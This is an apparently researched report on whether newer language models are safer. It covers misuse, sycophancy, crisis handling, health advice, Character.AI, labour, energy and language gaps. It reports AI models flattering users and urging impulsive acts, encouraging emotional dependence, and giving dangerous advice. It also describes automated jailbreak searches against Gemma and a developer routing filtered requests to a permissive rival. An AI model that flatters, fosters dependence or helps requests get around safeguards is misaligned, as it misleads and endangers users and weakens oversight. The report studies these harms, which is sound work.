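Suppose 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model. Half get past its safeguards, and its help raises their chance of success by one percentage point. The model adds five successful attacks a year. Its successor raises the chance by ten points, but only 5% of people get past its safeguards. It also adds five attacks, so the better safeguards have offset the greater capability.

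However, the 950 people the new model refuses may go elsewhere. If half of them switch to a weaker rival model that has no effective safeguards and raises their chance of success by five percentage points, they would carry out about 24 more successful attacks. The first company's figures would not include these attacks.

People do switch models in this way. After Anthropic's filter blocked the virus application, the developer of the scientists' service set it up to send such requests to a more permissive competitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that attackers may use several models in the same operation. FAR.AI concludes that everyone's safety depends largely on whichever capable model within reach has the weakest safeguards.

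Strong safeguards are still useful, because the other models a misuser can turn to are often less capable. The bird flu researcher got less help from two weak models than a stronger one could have given. AISI estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If only closed models have a dangerous ability, and their safeguards hold, the safeguards delay misuse by roughly that long but don't prevent it. Defenders can use this "adaptation buffer", as AISI calls it, to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that attackers will soon be able to find.

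The claim that safeguards have kept up is most plausible for biological weapons, where companies have put in the most work and novices face obstacles besides a lack of information, but even there it applies only to the best-defended models. It is much less plausible for hacking, because models have become better at it very quickly, safeguards are uneven, and criminals have already used models to steal data on a large scale. Better jailbreak resistance may not help much against fraud and disinformation, since a scammer's request for a friendly message looks like anybody else's.

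The available evidence on real misuse doesn't show whether the models have become harder to misuse. Anthropic chose the cases it reported because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical. Companies also don't know how many offenders they failed to catch. If a company banned 800 accounts one year and 1,200 the next, misuse might have grown, or the company might have gained users or become better at detecting offenders. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in these cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. That could mean the safeguards work, but the public has no access to the Mythos models, and more careful offenders may have escaped notice.

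The reports also rarely show what would have happened without AI. The groups behind the Russian spying and the extortion were active before they had these tools. To estimate how much harm the models added, researchers would need to compare similar groups with and without them, or at least measure changes in victims' losses. They would also need data on the use of open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without leaving a record with the developer. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises such models, so the companies' reports may miss much of the misuse by one of the best-funded groups of attackers.

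## Are people who confide in chatbots or follow their advice safer now?

Even people who use a chatbot as its maker intended can be harmed by following bad medical advice, depending on the chatbot for company, or hearing from it that a reckless plan is good. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models are better at recognising when a user is in danger. But their advice is not clearly safer, and they take the user's side about as much as models did in 2024.

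### How a conversation can do harm

Suppose the man who takes warfarin talks to a chatbot about his back every evening. It answers every question immediately and in a friendly tone, so he begins to trust it. He tells it about his heart condition, then about his fear of losing his job. After a month he mentions some unexplained bruises, a possible sign of bleeding, and says he doesn't want to bother his doctor. If the chatbot replies that he knows his own body best, he may put off an appointment he needs. A test for hallucination would miss this reply because it contains no made-up fact.

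People can also become attached to a chatbot. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study of users of Replika, an AI companion app. About 37% called their Replika a "partner", and users were more satisfied with the relationship than with their close friendships. When an update suddenly changed how Replika behaved, users reported feelings of loss and betrayal. These people had chosen a companion app, so they probably don't represent all ChatGPT users. But their reaction shows that a company can hurt attached users just by replacing a model.

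Talking to a program can help too. Keeman and Keeman cite a trial in which Woebot, a chatbot, significantly reduced symptoms of depression in young adults. Woebot predates ChatGPT, so the trial is weak evidence about the general-purpose chatbots people mostly confide in now.

### How training on approval produces flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

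OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During post-training, the company scores the model's answers using several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A simplified score with two signals shows why this matters:

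score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

Here *w* is the weight given to users' approval. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has no weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.6. If approval makes up half the score, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training will push the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes something similar happened. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

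OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. They included no test for sycophancy, and the results of the other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause it. OpenAI afterwards began adding sycophancy tests and promised to block releases over faults of this kind.

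Sycophancy can therefore rise and fall within a single model generation. The incentive for it also exists outside OpenAI. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes research in which the human preference datasets used for post-training rewarded answers that protect a user's self-image.

### Are newer models less sycophantic?

The same research tested 11 models and found that in 48% of cases they sided with whichever party to a moral conflict the user claimed to be. If a husband and wife separately asked such a model about their argument, it could tell each of them that they were right.

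To see whether sycophancy is changing, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, with two messages for each decision in which the user leaned in opposite directions. A grading model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply. All 102 models gave more arguments for it than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the estimated change, a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, has been statistically indistinguishable from zero.

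The test covers many models but only their first replies, so it would miss any increase in sycophancy as a user keeps pushing. In about 27% of cases the grader found no arguments on either side, and the researchers counted these as balanced.

An average across companies can also hide large changes within one of them. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts that invited flattery or agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5. Without any added instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. The worst answers came when users demanded praise. When one user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", a model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci.

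The rise and fall is probably real, since it appeared in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data, but the method has several weaknesses. The main grader was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models tested and got the best score. A grader from another company gave lower sycophancy scores overall, which makes simple favouritism less likely. The five people who checked the grader were Keough, three members of his family and one other person. The Gemini 2.0 group had no Pro model, so the generations don't match exactly. Among the Flash models alone, the score was 1.86 for Gemini 2.0 and 2.08 for Gemini 3.0, which is slightly worse.

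Sycophancy was also fairly easy to reduce. A short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average score across all models from 2.21 to 1.16. Companies could add such an instruction to their products, although Keough's scores don't measure whether users would find the blunter answers less helpful.

It is unclear whether more capable models are less sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy* describes a study of 17 models in which larger size and training in reasoning made models less sycophantic, while other post-training made them more so. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models repeated users' preferred answers more often. When Conlon and Schwardmann tested three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, sycophancy changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

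### Does flattery lead people into worse decisions?

Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

A chatbot that pushed people further towards what they already wanted would widen the gap between the two sides. For example, if adventurous people would invest £70 of £100 and cautious people £40, the £30 gap between them would grow. In the experiment, the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations. People also gave more accurate answers to questions that had a correct one. Of 249 researchers surveyed before or alongside the study, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

 

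The more sycophantic chatbot was less useful, and the gap among people who used it did not differ reliably from the gap among people who had decided alone. Participants also liked it slightly less, whereas users in OpenAI's trial of the April 2025 update reacted favourably.

These results are reassuring about ordinary choices, but they come from short chats about tasks such as investing and sharing money with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann also describe an experiment on personal conflicts by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which people who consulted a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair a relationship than people who consulted one designed to push back. That experiment doesn't show whether either group did worse than people without AI. Both findings could be right, because a chatbot can supply useful facts about investing but usually gets only one side of a quarrel.

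### Recognising a crisis

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this claim in March 2026 by comparing GPT-4o with two small, newer models, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model o4-mini.

A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. The researchers ran every scenario five times with each model, producing 210 conversations and 2,100 answers. An automated grader scored each answer from 1 (worst) to 10 (best) on six dimensions.

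| Dimension | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 | Improved |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 | Worsened |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.77 | 8.67 | Worsened |
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 | No significant change |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 9.66 | No significant change |
| Boundaries between user and AI | 9.91 | 9.83 | 9.89 | No significant change |
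| Weighted total | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 | No significant change |

The fall in reliability is the least certain of the three changes. Across seven scores, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in ten.

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini differ much more at critical moments than they do on average. In one scenario, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm describes acute distress. GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 in the second and third answers, and in two of the five runs it failed to recognise the crisis at that stage. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the panic attack scenario, however, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64. GPT-5-mini was more likely to give medical advice itself instead of leaving the question to a professional.

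The empathy result doesn't prove that the protesters were wrong. The typical score was 9 out of 10, which left little room to show differences. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface with a plain instruction, whereas many protesters had talked with GPT-4o in ChatGPT for months. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's answers varied more and that people remembered the best ones, but did not test this.

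The grader is a larger concern because it is a product of the first author's company, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of independent clinicians. The comparison also doesn't separate model generation from size, because GPT-4o was a full-sized model and the other two were small. The improvement in crisis detection is more impressive because it came from a smaller model, but the smaller size might also explain the decline in advice safety.

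### Health advice in real conversations

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which ran from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7, based on how likely and severe harm would be and whether the answer included safeguards such as advice to see a doctor. Each conversation got the score of its worst answer, and the researchers counted a score of 3 or less as high-risk. The median score was 6, but between 21% and 26% of conversations in each country were high-risk. In one, ChatGPT recommended diet and exercise to a user with severe anaemia who needed urgent care. In another, it advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed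 to the disease.

The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in every country.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had nearly the same rates, between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2 had a lower rate than GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe only India and Nigeria as exceptions to the trend. Their data included between 30 and 282 GPT-5.2 conversations per country. With only 30, one conversation changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

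To check whether the rise came from different people using the newer models, the researchers looked at the 240 users who had taken health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For these users, 19.0% of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1. The trend also remained after the researchers adjusted for country and the type of health question.

Even so, the newer model may not have caused the rise. The same person may ask harder questions a few months later, perhaps because they are sicker or trust ChatGPT more. Conversations may also have become longer, which gives each one more chances to contain a bad answer. If each answer has a 5% chance of being high-risk, a conversation with three answers has a 14% chance of containing at least one, and a conversation with six has a 26% chance. Doubling the length could therefore give users more bad advice and produce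 most of a rise like the one in the table, even if the answers themselves got no worse.

Newer models may also refuse less, which would give them more chances to give bad advice. The study has no data on what happened to anyone's health, or on what people would have done without ChatGPT, which matters most for users who live far from a doctor. The grader was also a language model, and the researchers checked the conversations it flagged more thoroughly than the ones it passed.

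Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT changed, and their evidence supports this. They also found that small models did worse. GPT-5-mini's high-risk rate was 30.1% to 40.6%, depending on the country, compared with 19.0% to 24.3% for GPT-5. Users of the small models may have differed from other users, but the gap is consistent with the possibility that model size explains the less safe advice in the clinical assessment.

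The same advice can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. When the researchers gave the grader a summary of what each user had revealed in earlier chats, the share of 5,657 conversations rated high-risk rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. For example, ChatGPT had recommended heavy lifting to someone who wanted to tone their muscles. This looked fairly harmless until the summary showed that the person had had surgery on their small intestine. A chatbot that remembered earlier chats could prevent such mistakes, but its users would have less privacy.

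### Advice about scams, stalkers and lost accounts

Bad advice can also hurt people on subjects other than health. *HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts by people who had, for example, lost an account or feared that an abuser was tracking them. Each model answered every question five times.

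Experts wrote a checklist for each question, with points for including important facts and for avoiding known errors:

score = (points for facts included + points for errors avoided) ÷ all available points

One question concerns Tor, software that hides what a person does online. Its factual checklist gives 5, 5 and 3 points for including three facts, and 3 and 5 points for avoiding two errors. An answer that leaves out one of the 5-point facts and makes neither error scores 16 out of 21, or 76%, while a blank answer would score 38%. The average score of 82% across all models is therefore less impressive than it looks, although the full checklists also included points for tone and clarity.

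Most model families barely changed between versions of the same size, ranging from −3% for Grok to +2% for GLM, a Chinese family, but Qwen rose 16%. Much of Qwen's gain probably came from better presentation. The newer model committed 34% of the presentation faults on its checklists, down from 86%, while its share of the listed factual errors fell only from 12% to 7%.

About 14% of answers scored below 65%, and some were dangerous. Most models explained how to remove spyware but didn't warn that removing it suddenly could provoke a violent partner. One model suggested that a person hiding from an abuser wear a disguise to a shop, because "abusers rarely go to stores midday."

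Most of the researchers work at Google, and they used a Gemini model as the grader. Its scores correlated well with the experts' (0.85), and OpenAI's GPT-5.0 came first, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The test used single questions in English, so it can't show whether newer models have become better at asking a frightened user for more information.

### Dependence, self-harm and Character.AI

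Advice tests do not cover what happens when someone relies on a chatbot for comfort over a long period. In the health study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella closely read 128 high-risk conversations. In 16 of them, ChatGPT encouraged the user to rely on it instead of getting professional help. In one case, it presented itself as the main support for someone with severe, long-term mental distress. A separate analysis, described in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm. Those logs can't show how often such conversations end badly, because they come only from people who were harmed.

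The best-known allegations concern Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other families also sued. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports allegations that Character.AI's chatbot encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or caused other psychological harm.

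*Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (Citizen Digital, 2026) reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. A settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths. Setzer had already been struggling with his mental health, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the conversations. Those struggles could also have made him more vulnerable to what the chatbot said.

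Character.AI responded mainly by limiting who could use its product. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It later announced measures to direct users who mention suicide or self-harm towards help. The age limit could protect children even if the underlying model stayed the same, as long as the company can tell who is a child. Published figures on self-harm among users before and after the change would help show whether it worked.

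The conversations created another problem when the company went bankrupt. It filed on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its platform up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the sale covered private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. Children had talked to "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

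The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, arguing that Character.AI had promised not to sell users' data and that the proposed terms did not meaningfully limit what a buyer could do with it. The first bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it, and the company asked the court to keep the name of its financial backer confidential.

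Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that the deal is a sale to a data buyer. It says chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. State regulators still opposed the sale after the auction, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), and the court scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. The attorneys general had objected to the sale of any chats that users wrote as minors, which would include what a 19-year-old had confided to a character at 16.

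## What costs fall on workers, the environment and people with less access?

Making a model more truthful or polite doesn't remove the harms that come from building it and using it on a large scale. A correct answer about warfarin uses about as much electricity as a wrong one, and if a chatbot answers such questions so well that a clinic stops paying someone to answer them, that person loses a job. Better models may even increase these harms, because they attract more use.

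Many of the people affected never see a language model's answers. They include translators who lose work, people who live near a data centre, and workers who read violent text so that a model can learn to avoid it. Poor service in some languages is partly an exception, because it affects people who use the model and developers can reduce it by improving the answers.

### Young people in exposed jobs

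The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used the payroll company ADP's monthly records on 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how susceptible the work is to automation by a language model. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

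If the exposed jobs had kept pace, every 100 young workers in them would have become 110. Instead they became 89:

shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

The 19% is therefore a gap between two groups of jobs, not the share of young workers who were dismissed. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where AI mostly complements workers.

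Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. But some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. If employers wanted fewer graduates for some unrelated reason, hiring would fall in jobs that employ many graduates, whatever AI could do. But AI might also be why employers want fewer graduates, since models are good at reproducing what people learn from textbooks.

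The sample is another reason for caution, because it includes only firms that stayed in ADP's records throughout the period and overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The researchers' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that national surveys show smaller gaps, and that estimates which allow for overall changes in each firm's hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

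### Why the French and Canadian results look different

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people in France fell, but found no discernible fall in total employment (*Generative AI*, Banque de France post, October 2026). Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that this gap narrowed with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline in the exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, at about 75,000 hires a year.

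The French gap of about 21 percentage points isn't directly comparable to the American 19%, because the French figure counts hires and the American one counts people in work. Young French workers in exposed occupations also left permanent jobs less often, with contract endings down 23%. Suppose an employer has 500 young staff, hires 100 a year and loses 100. If hires fall by 28% and departures by 23%, it hires 72 people and loses 77. Its young workforce shrinks by only five, or 1%, but someone looking for a first job finds far fewer openings.

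The Banque de France's finding on total employment also comes from comparing firms that reported intensive AI use with other firms, whereas the Stanford study compared occupations. Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. A firm could hire fewer junior assistants without visibly changing its total staff much.

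Canadian evidence gives less support to the idea that AI is responsible for weaker hiring. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 regardless of how exposed jobs were to AI. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian firms had cut hiring in jobs with both high and low exposure, and that almost 90% of firms using AI reported no change in staff numbers.

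A fall in hiring across all jobs suggests a wider economic cause. Mehdi and Frenette mention the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people found it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations than in others, while the rates at which people left or lost jobs stayed similar. The Bank measured the change from 2019, so chatbots can't explain all of it.

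The three countries also have different economies, and the studies cover different ages. Signal49 describes Canadian figures for people aged 15 to 29, a group that includes teenagers with part-time jobs. A problem limited to new graduates in office work would be harder to detect in that group than among Americans aged 22 to 25.

Together, the studies make a loss of entry-level openings more plausible than mass unemployment. SIEPR, a Stanford economic research institute, reports that other researchers found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, which makes it harder to attribute the effects to ChatGPT alone. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a particular model generation, but the American gap grew while models improved, so the American data show no sign that better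 models have solved the problem.

### Energy and water

The electricity a model uses for one answer can fall while its total use rises:

total energy = training energy + (number of answers × average energy per answer)

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. Google also estimated that the energy for a median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, although this estimate relies on the company's measurements of its own product.

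A billion such prompts a day would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimated that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, over 4,700 times as much and about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. The agency's figures also cover film streaming, file storage and other kinds of AI, so they don't measure the energy use of language models alone.

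The comparison suggests that short text answers are a small part of the total, but the median doesn't show how much energy heavier uses take. If 99 people ask a short question and one person runs an agent for several hours, the median prompt is still a short question, even if the agent uses more electricity than everyone else combined. The figure also leaves out the energy used to train the model. Newer models write out long chains of reasoning and carry out whole tasks, so the extra work people give them could cancel out efficiency gains on simple prompts.

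At Google's figure for the median prompt, a billion prompts a day would use about 95 million litres of water a year. Google as a whole consumed about 31 billion litres in 2024, over a quarter more than in 2023. The per-prompt figure includes cooling at Google's data centres but not the water power stations use to generate their electricity. A data centre also does more damage if it takes water from a town with a shortage than if it takes it from a large lake.

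The environmental impact of an ordinary answer has probably fallen a lot, at least at Google, while the total impact of data centres has grown. Companies are still building data centres. Insee's *Avec l'essor de l'intelligence artificielle générative, l'investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from the French statistics agency, links AI to faster growth in American companies' investment in digital assets since late 2022. To find out how much of the extra electricity and water goes to language models, researchers would need companies to report training, chat and agent use separately.

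### People who get a worse service

A chatbot may be free to use in every country but give much better answers in some languages than in others. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor*. They counted a response as a failure if it repeated a false claim or didn't answer. NewsGuard's English-language results vary widely from audit to audit.

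| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51.33% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43.33% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 38.67% |
| French | 34.33% |

NewsGuard blames the results in Russian and Chinese on low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives. A chatbot that reads Russian perfectly can still give a false answer if most of the Russian pages it finds repeat the government's account.

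The failure rate in this test was almost nine points lower in French than in English. That rate combines falsehoods and refusals, but Sadeghi and colleagues report that chatbots made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. All seven languages in the audit have many speakers and a lot of text online. The audit doesn't cover people who use languages such as Yoruba or Quechua, for whom the problem may be a shortage of text of any kind.

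On tests of general knowledge, the gap between languages has narrowed. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did better in 24 of 26 languages than GPT-3.5 had done in English. In OpenAI's later tests on professionally translated questions, GPT-4o answered about 62% correctly in Yoruba and 89% in English, while o1, released the same year, answered about 75% and 92%. The gap fell from about 27 points to 17, partly because the English score had little room to rise, but the Yoruba score also improved by about 13 points.

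It is less clear whether the gap in news answers has narrowed. A single multilingual audit can't show a trend, and Stanford HAI's more recent test still found worse results in Hindi. Multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, while answers about yesterday's news also depend on what journalists have published in the language of the question. Developers can't make up for a lack of independent newspapers in a language by adding more of that language to the training text.

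The benefits of using AI at work are uneven too. Statistics Canada found that 35.9% of Canadian workers had used generative AI in their jobs in the year before March 2026 (Liang, 2026, *How AI is changing the workplace*). The share was 65.6% in professional, scientific and technical services but 16.3% in accommodation and food services. This gap isn't direct evidence of exclusion, since a cook may have less use for a chatbot. But if AI makes its users more productive and better paid, the gains will go mostly to office workers, and perhaps to those among them whose jobs are already secure.

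### The people who label the data

Some improvements in newer models depend on unpleasant work. To build a filter that recognises abuse, a developer needs examples of abuse that somebody has read and labelled correctly. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture. Sama paid them between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Workers told *Time* that the material had distressed them.

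ChatGPT users therefore saw less abusive text partly because poorly paid people had read a great deal of it. A test that counted only slurs in the model's answers would measure that benefit but not the burden on these workers. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) lists the unjust extraction of labour and the extraction of natural resources among the harms gathered from 167 papers.

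Developers now use models for some grading that people used to do, which could reduce distressing work. But new products need new kinds of labelled data, and a company can hire experts for difficult questions while contractors still screen violent material. Without regular figures on how many people do this work, what they earn and how it affects their health, nobody can tell whether conditions have improved across the industry.

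### Are these ethical risks of language models at all?

One could argue that these are ordinary effects of technology. Spreadsheets replaced some clerks, video streaming also needs data centres, and companies underpaid workers long before chatbots existed. On this view, society should deal with these problems through employment law, energy policy and welfare payments rather than expect a model's developer to solve them.

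The argument has some force for jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from DG Trésor, the French Treasury, says the net effect of AI on employment is uncertain, because AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labour. DG Trésor adds that studies can't yet determine the total effect, partly because too little time has passed. If AI creates more jobs than it removes, a tax on chatbots could hurt some of the people it was meant to protect.

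Domínguez Hernández and colleagues accept that many of these harms resemble those of other data-intensive technologies, but argue that researchers still need to study them because the widespread use of large models may bring new problems and complicate old ones. Developers can share responsibility for a harm even if it isn't unique to language models.

The reply is most convincing where developers have a direct choice. OpenAI chose the contractor that labelled its data and could have required better pay. Developers decide which languages to test before release and how large a model to use for a simple question. They have less control over whether an employer uses a model to help junior staff or to avoid hiring any, so governments and employers are more responsible for the effects on jobs. Even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, a 23-year-old translator who can't find work this year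 may not be able to wait.

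## Why do some risks fade in new models while others stay?

Slurs have almost disappeared from chatbots' ordinary answers, but chatbots still take the user's side about as much as they did in 2024. Studies of a single risk can't explain this difference. Three recent studies cover many risks or many companies, and an older one examined which safety problems shrink as models become more generally capable.

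### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models are open-weight, so researchers can still run the old ones. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) used a program to search for prompts that made each of four generations produce harmful text. An attack counted as successful if a grading model judged the answer harmful and not a refusal.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Gemma 1 (2024) | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
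|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Chemical and biological harm | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Harmful requests with no disguise | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Overall, Gemma 3 was the easiest generation to misuse and Gemma 4 the hardest, but the results differed greatly between categories. Attacks that asked for misinformation succeeded about seven times as often against Gemma 4 as against Gemma 1.

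Mitra ran the search only three times per model. With so few runs, all of one model's results would be higher than all of another's by chance one time in ten (in 2 of the 20 possible orderings). Gemma 3 did worse than Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 in every run, and also when the requests were not disguised, so the rise and fall is plausible but not certain. The misinformation figure for Gemma 4 is shakier because it varied widely between runs, and because a larger grading model, rechecking nine misinformation answers that the first had rated harmful, agreed on only six.

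The study can't show what went wrong with Gemma 3. It was the first Gemma model that could accept images, and Mitra suggests that this change may have disrupted earlier safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so the problem was fixable. Each model tested was also larger than the one before, so the study can't separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of size.

### New generations and point releases

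*The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) reports a more optimistic result from an audit of 18 models from six developers, conducted between February and June 2026. The models filled in blanks in short passages by choosing from five options, ranging from a good response to a bad one. For example, a passage might describe an assistant whose manager insists on a wrong sales figure, with options ranging from correcting the manager to agreeing. Most of the traits the audit measured were faults, such as overconfidence, several forms of sycophancy, and treating a weak argument as equal to a strong one.

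| Change of generation | Traits on which the newer model did better |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 mini to Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

The newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons, but smaller steps between models showed no such pattern. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did better than the earlier model, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 respectively, on four of eight traits. Grok 4.1 Fast did better than Grok 4 Fast on four of six.

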